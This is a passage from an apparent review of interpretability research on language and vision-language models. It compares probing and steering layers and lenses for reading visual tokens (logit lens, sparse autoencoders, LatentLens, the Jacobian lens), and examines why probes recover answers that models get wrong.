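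Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a text model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention modules). They used probes to select the 16 heads that best distinguished true from false answers. Steering those heads with mean differences made the model more truthful than steering 16 random heads. But when they optimised the edits instead, random heads often worked just as well. Editing a single head was sometimes enough, and none of the heads for which this worked had high probe accuracy. The advantage of the selected heads had come largely from the quality of the steering vectors, so it was not good evidence that truthfulness is localised in those heads. The same could be true of a layer where mean-difference steering works unusually well.

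*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation. It reports that edits to facts are more robust when they target the components that retrieve the fact, identified through a detailed analysis of the model's mechanism. Simpler localisation methods found components that only convert the fact into an output, and after edits to these components the model could still produce the fact in other formats. Knowing where a model retrieves a fact can therefore help with editing it, but neither a successful edit nor successful steering shows where the information is stored.

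A direction added at layer 10 remains in the running sum at layer 20 unless later layers counteract it. The best layer for steering must be late enough that the direction has a form the following layers respond to, and early enough that they can act on it. It need not be the layer where the concept is stored. Later layers sometimes do counteract the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a language model at one layer faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers affected the output. Steering several layers together could therefore work for an idea even if steering any single layer does not.

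*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares steering and probing for emotions in three models that accept text, images and sound.

| Model | Best layer for probing (relative depth) | Best layer for steering (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

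The paper's headline figure is that steering at the best layers is 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, but this compares steering four layers with steering one. When only one layer is steered in both cases, the ratio for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni is about 7, and the confidence interval for the better layer just includes zero. In MiniCPM-o, even steering four layers had no clear effect, so its best steering layer may be due to noise.

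The distance between the two peaks also means little if one of the curves is nearly flat. In three text models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe accuracy hardly changed from three-eighths of the depth onward, so the "best" layer for probing may be barely better than one ten layers away. Wang and colleagues' data are still evidence against choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the emotion probe was most accurate at the last layer, but adding the direction for joy there had no more effect than adding a random direction.

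## At what depth do images and words share a representation?

Visual tokens need not resemble words when they enter the language model, and researchers disagree about the depth at which the two become similar. Some argue that the resemblance appears only in the middle or late layers, while others argue that it is already present at the input. Much of the disagreement arises because their methods compare visual tokens with different things.

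### Reading visual tokens through the output vocabulary

The logit lens gives each word w the score u_w·h(i, ℓ), where u_w is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Neo and colleagues applied it to the visual tokens of LLaVA 1.5, using 170 photographs in which one object filled about half the width and a third of the height. At each layer, they measured the share of the object's patches whose highest-scoring word was the object's name. For each photograph, this share peaked at 23.7 per cent on average, and the peak came on average at layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average peak was only 6.5 per cent, at layer 25.1 of 29. Veikherman and colleagues used the same lens in 2026 and found that the depth at which a meaning appears varies from object to object.

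It is surprising that the lens works on visual tokens at all, because the model is never trained to predict a word at those positions. The count is also strict, since it excludes words that describe a patch well but don't name the object, such as "diam", the start of "diamond", for a patch on a patterned sweater.

The main limitation is that u_w is suited to the last layer. Suppose an early layer represents "dog" along a direction a, and the later layers turn a into u_dog. If a and u_dog are at right angles, the score for "dog" at the early layer is zero for every picture of a dog. A low score therefore means that the state is not yet in output form, but the state may still resemble text in some other way.

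Another experiment by Neo and colleagues shows that an object's tokens already contain information the model needs at the input of the language model, some 25 layers before the logit lens works best. They replaced the visual tokens on and next to an object there, 33 on average, with an average token. LLaVA 1.5 then no longer mentioned the object in 72 per cent of the descriptions that had included it. Replacing 40 random tokens had this effect in 2 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 40 images, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

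Logit lens readings from late layers can also be misleading. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens decoded image patches at layers 26 to 28 as commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text representations, the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". When Krojer and colleagues applied the lens to pictures of written words, a patch showing the word "couch" gave "potato", which is a plausible next word but doesn't describe the patch.

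### Features learned from text

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, wanted a comparison that works at every layer, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ z_k d_k, with most of the z_k equal to zero.

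Each direction d_k is a feature, and many features have a short description based on the texts that activate them. Venhoff and colleagues used autoencoders trained only on text, one for each layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. To keep the autoencoders valid, they froze both Gemma and the image encoder, CLIP, and trained only a linear connector between the two models.

Venhoff and colleagues then measured, at each layer, the squared error with which the text autoencoder reconstructs the visual tokens, the share of features that become active, and whether the features fit the picture. To judge the fit, they discarded features that are active too often, took the three strongest across all visual tokens, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions matched something in the image. All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the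 language model's features before that depth.

The conclusion applies only to comparisons with text at the same layer. If a visual token at layer 2 resembled text at layer 10, the autoencoder for layer 2 would still reconstruct it badly. The squared error also grows with the length of the vector. At the same relative error, a vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared error, and the longer vector may also push more features over their activation thresholds. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in nine other models had longer vectors than text tokens, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. Part of the early mismatch in Gemma could therefore come from a difference in length. This problem affects the feature descriptions less.

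The late convergence also does not occur in every model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements and found it in Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the visual tokens never came to match the text features. When they added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the connector's training loss, the visual tokens fitted the text features immediately, and the features matched the image more than three times as often.

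Yet the effect on the models' answers was mixed. Llama improved on most benchmarks, while Gemma 2 2B usually became slightly worse. A model can evidently use visual tokens well even when its text features describe them poorly, so understanding a picture does not require this kind of similarity to text.

A match also does not show that a feature is active in the right place. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside that object's bounding box. In Gemma 2 2B, it did for 93 per cent of the features with the DINOv2 encoder but for only 20 per cent with CLIP. A background token could activate the "cat" feature while the cat was elsewhere in the image. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP and checked only whether a feature matched the image as a whole.

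### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, drops the restriction to a single layer of text. It has three steps:

1. Run about three million short descriptions of image regions through the language model, and store hidden states of their words from eight layers.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between a visual token's hidden state and all the stored states, whichever layer they come from.
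3. Return the five closest words together with their phrases, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues trained connectors for all nine pairings of three image encoders with three frozen language models, and added six released models. They gave GPT-5 the five words and the image, with a red box around the patch and its neighbours. They counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was related in meaning to something in the box, or named something elsewhere in the image.

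With LatentLens, 68 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable across all 15 models and all layers tested. The logit lens reached 24 per cent, and an older method that compares visual tokens with the language model's input vectors for single words reached 32 per cent. In the nine trained combinations, the logit lens stayed below 25 per cent in the early layers and often rose steeply in the late ones, while LatentLens mostly scored 60 to 85 per cent at every depth, including the input.

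To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them in 84.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The reported value of 0.68 implies a chance agreement of about 51 per cent and places the judge's agreement roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The judge therefore applies the criterion much as its designers do, but the criterion may still be easy to meet, and two other results suggest that it is.

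A connector trained for only 100 steps scored 12 per cent, which is a reasonable estimate of the score for unrelated words. Another connector, which learned only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, scored about 38 per cent, although the words that counted were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A token can therefore count as interpretable without revealing anything about the objects in the picture. The ordinary connector for the same pair of networks scored 72 per cent, and the 34-point difference between it and the top-or-bottom connector is better evidence of shared content than the headline figure.

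The comparison with the older lenses is also uneven. LatentLens chooses among words from descriptions of pictures, while the other two choose from the entire vocabulary, including punctuation and fragments of words. Restricting all three to the same words would be fairer. The difference in available words can't explain the whole advantage, though, because the barely trained connector had the same words available and scored only 12 per cent.

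Krojer and colleagues also tried to improve the logit lens by adding a learned correction at each layer, a method known as the tuned lens. It hardly helped for one pair of networks and made the results worse for three others. The correction is trained to match the model's final output, but the model was never trained to describe the image patch in its output at a visual token.

The average share of visual tokens that were interpretable varied widely among the released models. It was 86 per cent for Molmo-7B, 78 per cent for Molmo-72B, between 55 and 62 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33 to 35 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in all the models is therefore too strong.

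### Early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens searches text representations from all stored layers, so it also shows which layer's text representations a visual token resembles. With the language model OLMo-7B and the encoder SigLIP, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. From layer 8 onward, the matches came mainly from the same layer as the visual token. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It occurs in all six released models, although in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap is only to layer 4.

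A plausible reason is that a word enters the language model as a vector that is the same in every context and takes in its context over several layers, whereas a visual token has already passed through a complete image encoder and so starts at a stage that text reaches only later. In the frozen models, the cosine similarity between a text token and its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. This would also explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B loses little when its visual tokens skip the first six layers, as Palacios and colleagues found.

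Some or all of the leap could arise because the method does not centre the states. If the stored text states at one layer shared a large component with the visual tokens, that layer would supply the closest matches for every token. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the matches do come from layer 16 at every depth. Krojer and colleagues found no sign that a few extreme dimensions dominate the similarities, but a shared component can be spread over all dimensions. Repeating the search with centred states would show how much of the leap remains.

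### Making a picture from a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested similarity by constructing pictures. They took the hidden state of a word such as "Jupiter" at layer ℓ and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Call the result t. For an image, they subtracted the average state of a plain grey picture from each patch's state p_i and formed a weighted average:

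v = Σ α_i (p_i − p_grey).

The weights α_i are larger for patches that resemble t and lie near the centre. They started from a grey image and changed its pixels step by step to increase cos(t, v). Without restrictions, such a search tends to produce noise that scores well only because of quirks in the model, so they built the picture from components at many resolutions and applied random shifts and noise during the search. GPT-5, which was not used in the search, was then asked to guess what the picture showed.

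They did this for more than 100 concepts at seven of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers. In the main results, GPT-5 received the category as a hint, as in "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?" The table gives approximate recognition rates at layer 1.

| Category (number of concepts) | With hint (%) | Without hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (10) | over 50 | 45 |
| Seasons (4) | 70 | near 0 |
| Activities (10) | 50 | 15 |
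| Celebrations (6) | 30 | near 0 |
| Famous people (10), nationalities (10), tasks for a language model (5) | near 0 | near 0 |

The hint matters most for seasons, where a random guess is right one time in four. Animals provide the best evidence, because a random guess is very unlikely to be right and the result hardly depends on the hint. A failure is less informative than a success, because the search may have missed a picture that exists.

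Some of the pictures contain the written word instead of the thing it names. Wybitul and colleagues did not count them, but report that successes for objects and cities without a hint often involved such writing. Those cases still link text and image, but they match a word to a picture of that word rather than to a picture of the thing.

At layers 15 and 20, recognition dropped almost to zero in nearly every category, and it recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. The search settings can't fully explain the drop, because the same settings worked at layer 10. A test with photographs of apples and oranges suggests that averaging over patches contributed. In roughly the same layers of Gemma 3, the words "apple" and "orange" were both closer to the average state for white noise than to the average state for either fruit. When Wybitul and colleagues used only the best-matching patch of each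 photograph, the right fruit still scored higher. InternVL 3 8B showed neither problem, and its pictures of animals stayed recognisable through the middle layers. The collapse is therefore a property of Gemma 3, or of this method applied to Gemma 3, not of vision-language models in general.

### Following a state to the output

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted a method for text models, the Jacobian lens, to images. (The title refers to a theory of consciousness that inspired the study. They do not claim that the models are conscious.) Where the logit lens treats an early state as if it were a final one, the Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to it. A small change δ in a hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final hidden state by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives. Huang and Wang averaged these matrices over many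 questions about images to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer. The score of word w is then

u_w · Norm(J_ℓ (h − μ_ℓ)),

where μ_ℓ is the average state for a set of ordinary photographs and Norm is the model's final normalisation. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix and μ_ℓ to zero gives the logit lens.

J_ℓ need not be square, so the method also works in the image encoder and the connector, with the same output vocabulary as in the language model. Huang and Wang gave Qwen3-VL-8B 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, without a question, and ranked all words by their scores for the average visual state. The rank of the object's name improved towards the end of the encoder and stayed about the same through the connector. It got worse at the start of the language model, then improved again and ended better than in the encoder.

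At layer 32 of the language model, subtracting μ_ℓ raised the share of photographs with the object's name among the top ten words from 0.8 to 69.5 per cent. Without the subtraction, words such as "photo" and "image" filled the top ranks for almost every picture. This is a much stronger form of the problem described in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, and it suggests that many low scores for older lenses reflect what all images have in common.

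The drop at the start of the language model is probably due to the lens. The connector's output is the language model's input, and the running sum preserves it, so the object's identity can't be lost between the two and return later. But Huang and Wang computed J_ℓ differently in the language model. In the encoder and connector, it is an average over image patches. In the language model, it is an average that gives equal weight to visual tokens, text tokens and the tokens of the chat format, though later layers may treat these positions differently. A lens fitted to the visual tokens alone would show whether the drop is real.

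### Changing the country behind a flag

For each word w, the same matrices give a direction, J_ℓᵀu_w, along which moving a hidden state raises the word's score fastest. Huang and Wang used these directions to change how Qwen3-VL-8B identifies a flag. They ran the model twice with the same question, once with the Canadian flag and once with the Australian flag. At every layer of the language model, they took the part of the hidden state from the Canadian run that lies along a set of directions for the two countries and replaced it with the corresponding part from the Australian run.

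When the question asked for the country, nearly all answers changed as intended, even with a single direction per country. When it asked for the capital, using about eight directions for forms of the country's name, such as "Canada" and "Canadian", changed fewer than half of the answers to the new capital. Using only five directions, chosen to reconstruct the hidden state as well as possible, changed nearly all of them.

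The lower figure may be the better estimate of how much the concept of the country matters. The directions that reconstruct the state come from runs where the model answers a question about capitals, and in the later layers the state may already contain the answer. Huang and Wang excluded the capitals' names when choosing directions, but word directions overlap, so replacing the state along the others could still transfer part of "Canberra". However, sets of directions for a country also changed answers about its currency and continent, and in a comparison of nine models the set stayed the same for all questions.

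They also tested whether the directions were necessary and sufficient. Inserting the flag's components along 35 country directions into a run with a grey image restored the correct capital in about 85 per cent of cases. Removing them from the original run also made the answer wrong in only 15 per cent of cases, so the model apparently has further information about the country outside those directions.

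These changes take place where the model prepares its answer, so they reveal little about the visual tokens. Kravets and colleagues intervened on visual tokens by subtracting or adding text features at selected patches, which in one example changed "a running dog" to "a running cat". Their results show that visual tokens can respond to directions learned from text, but they had trained the models' connectors to fit those directions.

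### Similar to which text?

The findings conflict less if we separate three questions: whether visual tokens resemble text at the same layer, whether they resemble text at any layer, and whether they are ready for output.

| Question | Evidence | Model | Depth in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to text at the same layer? | Text autoencoders (Venhoff and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | From about layer 18 of 26 |
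| Similar to text at the same layer? | Text autoencoders (Kravets and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | At no layer |
| Similar to text at the same layer? | Synthesised images (Wybitul and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | From layer 1 for some concepts, hardly at layers 15 and 20 |
| Similar to text at any layer? | LatentLens (Krojer and colleagues) | 15 models | From the input |
| Ready for output? | Logit lens (Neo and colleagues) | LLaVA 1.5 | Best around layer 26 of 33 |
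| Ready for output? | Jacobian lens (Huang and Wang) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Best in the later layers |

If visual tokens enter the language model in a form like that of middle-layer text, an autoencoder for layer 2 will fail on them and LatentLens will succeed. Similarity between visual and text tokens at the same layer will also rise towards the middle of the network, where Palacios and colleagues found the closest match between images and captions. In a frozen model, most of this convergence would come from changes in the text representations, because the visual tokens change so little. The logit lens succeeds in still later layers, where the states resemble outputs.

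Text goes through the last of these changes too. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) studied five models that can also generate images. They took the hidden state of a word in a question, adjusted its mean and spread, put it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing", and had the model generate an image. For "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", the state at "animal" produced an elephant, which neither the question nor the answer names. When they took the state from one fixed layer per model, the images showed the unnamed object for at least two thirds of such questions in every model. That layer ranged from layer 6 of 28 in Liquid to layer 27 of 28 in Show-o2. The logit lens and two related methods placed the unnamed object among their top ten words for at most four questions per model. A low score on the logit lens is therefore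 weak evidence that images and text differ, since a text state that clearly contains a concept can score just as low.

The results still conflict on how early images and words become similar when compared at the same layer. The similarity appears late or not at all with autoencoders, but at layer 1 with synthesised images. Centring accounts for some of the difference. In the earlier example, pictures of a red and a blue mug had the states (10, 1) and (10, −1). Suppose the words "red" and "blue" have the states (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Before centring, the picture of the red mug and the word "red" have a cosine similarity of −0.98. After subtracting the average picture state from the picture's state and the average word state from the word's, the similarity is 1. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the entire state, including the 10, so it can fail on visual tokens that represent colour exactly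 as text does.

However, Huang and Wang centred both the image and text states and still found little similarity. They connected CLIP to Gemma 2 9B and tested whether the cosine similarity between an image's state and the state for an object's name could identify images of that object. Its performance stayed near chance throughout training, whereas similarity restricted to the directions from their lens improved steadily. They averaged the similarities over all layers, which could hide a good match in a few of them, and averaged the text states over the input positions instead of using only the word itself. Gemma was also frozen, unlike the language model in a fully trained vision-language model such as InternVL 3. No study has yet applied autoencoders, LatentLens and image synthesis to the same model with the same concepts, so it is unclear whether the disagreement about the first layers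 comes from the models or the methods.

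## Why can a probe find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one?

In an early example from *Vision language models are blind* (2024), models often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped, yet linear probes on the connector's output in two open models solved two tasks of this kind with at least 99.58 per cent accuracy. Later studies report similar gaps between probe and model accuracy and explain them in different ways. Expectations learned in training may override the evidence. The model may fail to combine facts that it can read individually, or the evidence may be in a form that it can't turn into the right word. The probe may also have learned the task from its labels, in which case the model may never have worked out the answer.

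### The three-legged ostrich

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) use "visual ignorance" for cases where a model can represent the evidence a question depends on but doesn't use it to determine the answer. Their pictures come from VLMBias, a benchmark of familiar things with an unexpected detail, such as a three-legged ostrich. They asked the same counting question about both pictures in each of 197 pairs, one ordinary and one edited. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it was right about the ordinary picture, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

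Zhou and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on the answer state at each layer to assign a probability to every count from 1 to 9. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs for which the model had given the correct count, then applied them to edited pictures for which it had given the expected count instead of the true one. In 49.8 per cent of these cases for the 3B model, and 62.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe gave the true count a probability above 50 per cent at some earlier layer where it was over 90 per cent accurate on new photographs. In later layers, the probes favoured the expected count.

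Requiring the probe to favour the true count at only one layer is a generous criterion, because each extra layer gives it another chance to do so by mistake, and two and three are easy to confuse. A useful baseline would be how often "three" passes 50 per cent at some layer for an ordinary, two-legged ostrich.

The pairs allow a stricter analysis. For each pair and layer, Zhou and colleagues computed

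u = s(edited) − s(ordinary) and M = t(edited) − t(ordinary),

where s is the probe's score for the true count of the edited picture minus its score for the expected count, and t is the same difference in the model's output scores. If the model uses what the probe reads, pairs with a large u should also have a large M. In the 3B model, an increase of one standard deviation in u went with an increase in M of only 0.123 in layers 12 to 23, but 0.876 in layers 24 to 35. Rewording the question gave almost the same late value, 0.909. In the 7B model and LLaVA-1.6-7B the link also became consistently strong only late, from relative depths of 0.59 and 0.77.

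Part of this contrast comes from the probes. They were trained only on photographs that the model had counted correctly, so the label was always the word the model was about to write. In the late layers, a probe can succeed by detecting that word, and its score then follows the output regardless of what the picture shows. In the 3B model, probe accuracy also rose sharply only after layer 16, so the range from 12 to 23 includes layers with poor probes, which add noise to u and weaken its link with M.

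Zhou and colleagues tested the 3B model with patching, which doesn't depend on the probes. They replaced the answer state for the ordinary picture with the one for the edited picture, one layer at a time, and measured how far the output scores moved towards the true count. The shift was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer. Within layer 27, the attention step added 0.160 and the feed-forward network added nothing measurable.

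At the last layer, the patched state alone determines the first word, so 0.301 is the average effect of the edit on the output. It multiplies the odds of the true count over the expected one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. This effect is small, and most of it appears at layer 27. Attention brings in information from other positions, so much of the evidence that influences the output apparently stays at the image and question positions until then. The result fits the evidence reaching the answer state late at least as well as it fits the evidence arriving early and an expectation then overriding it. Zhou and colleagues patched only this model, so it is unclear whether other models have a similar jump.

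They also fine-tuned the 3B model on pairs from the benchmark, which raised its accuracy on the pictures they analysed from 11.6 to 65.2 per cent. They then moved groups of the tuned layers into the original model. Replacing the last 14 to 20 layers improved accuracy most, while replacing only the middle layers raised it to 24.3 per cent. This is consistent with an effect in the later layers, but mixing layers from two models can itself cause failures.

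In a separate test on twelve benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues blurred each picture in seven steps, until even outlines were indistinguishable. Between 29 and 48 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, never changed. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent, but the unchanged answers were still 93.3 per cent correct. But an unchanged answer has to be as correct as it was for the sharp picture. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object would keep all its original "no" answers, most of them correct, even if it had used the sharp pictures to reach them.

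### Good features, poor answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with their own image encoders. They connected each of four encoders to the language model Vicuna without changing the encoder's weights. In one task, the first picture has a marked point and the second has four points labelled A to D, and the model must choose the one that corresponds to the marked point. To answer from the encoder alone, they compared the vector of the patch at the marked point with those at the four candidates and chose the most similar. This method needs no training, and they trained a small network only for the depth task. The table gives the results for DINOv2, one of the four encoders.

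| Task | Encoder alone (%) | Full model (%) | Full model, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match a point despite new light or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Choose the closer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Match the art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the picture with a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

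The full models often did no better with the picture than with a blank image, and they chose the answer letters in similar proportions with and without the picture. The same comparison of patches still mostly worked on the visual tokens inside the language model, though performance sometimes dropped sharply at the last layer. Adding as many as ten trainable vectors to the prompt hardly helped. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, with equal numbers of trainable weights. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks, and on the matching tasks it increased the model's attention to the marked points.

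This is good evidence that the language model was the weak point, but the gap doesn't mean that the model already contained the correct letter. The researchers' method receives the coordinates of the points and the instruction to compare them, whereas the model has to find the points, match them to their letters, compare them and write the result.

The models are also old. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scores 95.7 per cent on depth questions from the same benchmark, CV-Bench. That is higher than any of the 2025 encoder results for depth, so this particular gap doesn't apply to current models on ordinary photographs.

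Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined the value vectors of the image tokens. In attention, the question's tokens receive a weighted sum of these vectors. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the best value vectors matched parts of objects across pictures in 46.1 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for the connector's output. The 46.1 per cent is the best result over all layers and attention heads, so it is somewhat inflated. The value vectors got better at separating objects from the background up to layers 14 and 15, then got much worse.

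Liu and colleagues then compared the value vectors with the model's answers to the same questions. The table follows from their figures.

| Task | Both right (%) | Only value vectors right (%) | Only model right (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 47.8 | 33.3 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| Visual similarity | 72.6 | 18.5 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Matching parts of objects | 33.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 56.5 |

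On art style, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the model was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the value vectors 81.1 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, the value vectors would be right and the model wrong in about 37 per cent of cases. The actual figure was close to that, at 33.3 per cent, so the model made little use of the similarity in style. On matching parts, the model was right in 82 per cent of the cases where the value vectors were right, and most of its errors were on questions that the value vectors also got wrong, so little of the information in the value vectors went unused.

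Some of what the model takes from the image may even make its answers less accurate. When Liu and colleagues blocked the last ten layers from attending to keys that hardly varied between images, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 81.2 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

### Which object is closer, and which letter is correct

The depth study by Zou and Marttinen shows how much a gap depends on the label. They asked models which of two objects in a rendered scene was closer to the camera, and varied the objects' size and height in the picture. Closer objects usually look larger and sit lower. When both cues were right, Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 94.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent when size was misleading and to 42.8 per cent when height was. With misleading height, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy fell to 7.4 per cent, so it nearly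 always chose the object that the height cue favoured.

At each layer, Zou and Marttinen averaged the visual tokens of each object, subtracted one average from the other and trained a linear probe to tell which object was closer. They trained it on scenes where neither cue predicted depth. On scenes with a misleading height cue, the readout along the probe's direction was correct 99.0 per cent of the time, 56 percentage points more often than the model. The readout depends on the picture, since its accuracy dropped to 63 per cent with a grey picture and the same object positions, and to 49 per cent with another scene's picture.

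They also trained two probes on the answer state. One predicted which object was closer, and the other predicted which letter was correct. The order of the options varied, so when the mug was closer, the correct letter was A for "A: mug, B: sofa" and B for "A: sofa, B: mug". In rendered scenes, the object probe was generally near chance at every layer, while the letter probe reached 91.3 per cent accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.3 per cent in a LLaVA-OneVision model. In photographs, the letter probe peaked at 75.3 and 67.2 per cent respectively.

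| Closer object | Order of the options | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | Mug, sofa | A |
| Mug | Sofa, mug | B |
| Sofa | Mug, sofa | B |
| Sofa | Sofa, mug | A |

The object is the exclusive-or of the order and the letter. A linear probe couldn't read the object from the answer state even if that state contained the order and the letter along separate directions, just as it couldn't find the exclusive-or of colour and shape in the toy example of cubes and balls. A researcher who probed only for the object might conclude that depth information never reaches the answer state, but would conclude the opposite after probing only for the letter.

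When the model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the one it is about to write, so a letter probe that finds it doesn't reveal any knowledge the model failed to use. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, a probe that detects only the upcoming letter will also be right 80 per cent of the time. Measuring unused knowledge at the answer state therefore requires scoring the probe on the questions the model gets wrong.

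Zou and Marttinen also strengthened the depth signal by moving the two objects' visual tokens in opposite directions along the probe's direction, according to the order the probe had read. In Qwen, this raised accuracy on scenes with a misleading height cue from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent, while moving the tokens along random directions gave 41.5 per cent. In Gemma-4-12B, accuracy rose only from 34.0 to 37.6 per cent, although depth was just as readable from the language model's first layer on. The signal can evidently change Qwen's answers, but it has much less influence on Gemma's.

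### When the probe has more training than the model

Probes usually learn from thousands of labelled examples, while the model gets only a question. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained linear probes on up to 100,000 examples of yes-or-no questions about documents and simple graphics, such as "Is the red boxed region a title?" They compared the probe's accuracy at its best layer with the accuracy of the model's answers. In all three models they tested, the probe was more accurate on every task, and its best layer was often before the last. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that differences in decodability between layers don't amount to lost information, so the drop in probe accuracy after the best layer need not mean that the model lost any.

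Kawasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. The last three columns give the accuracy of the answers after tuning.

| Task | Best probe before tuning (%) | Answers before tuning (%) | All layers tuned (%) | Layers 13–43 tuned (%) | Layers 44–63 tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8 | 68.0 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 68.6 |
| Spelling of a word | 79.8 | 54.4 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 54.4 |
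| Parts of a document | 92.9 | 66.5 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 67.7 |
| Comparisons in a chart | 70.5 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 63.3 |

Tuning the middle layers narrowed the gap from 24.8 to 3.2 points for colours and shapes, and from 25.4 to 14.4 for spelling. Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that this works better than tuning all layers. Tuning the middle layers alone did better on two of the four tasks, by at most two points. Some schedules that tuned two groups of layers in turn did better, but the researchers tried nine alternatives to tuning all layers, and the best one differed between tasks.

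The last column may be the most informative, because tuning the last 20 layers hardly helped. It should have helped if the model had the answer by the middle layers and only failed to turn it into a word. A very low learning rate may be part of the reason tuning helped so little, although the same rate was enough for the middle layers.

The other columns suggest that a difference in training accounts for much of the gap. A probe trained on 100,000 examples can learn what the dataset counts as a title. When the model was trained on the same labels, the gap shrank to 4.3 points for colours and shapes and 9.5 for parts of a document. It was still 16.3 points for spelling, so training on the labels can't explain the whole gap.

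The choice of questions may also have favoured the probe, because Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got wrong. If the small model failed on the same yes-or-no questions, the correct label is always the opposite of its answer. A probe on the larger model could then detect whatever had misled the smaller one and predict the opposite answer. Running the probes on questions that weren't filtered this way would show whether the selection affected the results.

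Dan used probes for positions on the ground, and these positions also matter in *CueClash*. In one scene, a cube near the camera is 132 pixels wide and the gap between two objects further away is 60 pixels wide, but on the ground the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so the cube would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't. When given ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, the three models answered 99 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly, so they can apply the rules but fail to work out the layout from the picture.

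Probes on Qwen3-VL recover the layout about as accurately as exact pixel measurements allow. They therefore show that the information needed to work out the layout reaches the language model, but not that the model has worked it out.

### Facts that the model doesn't combine

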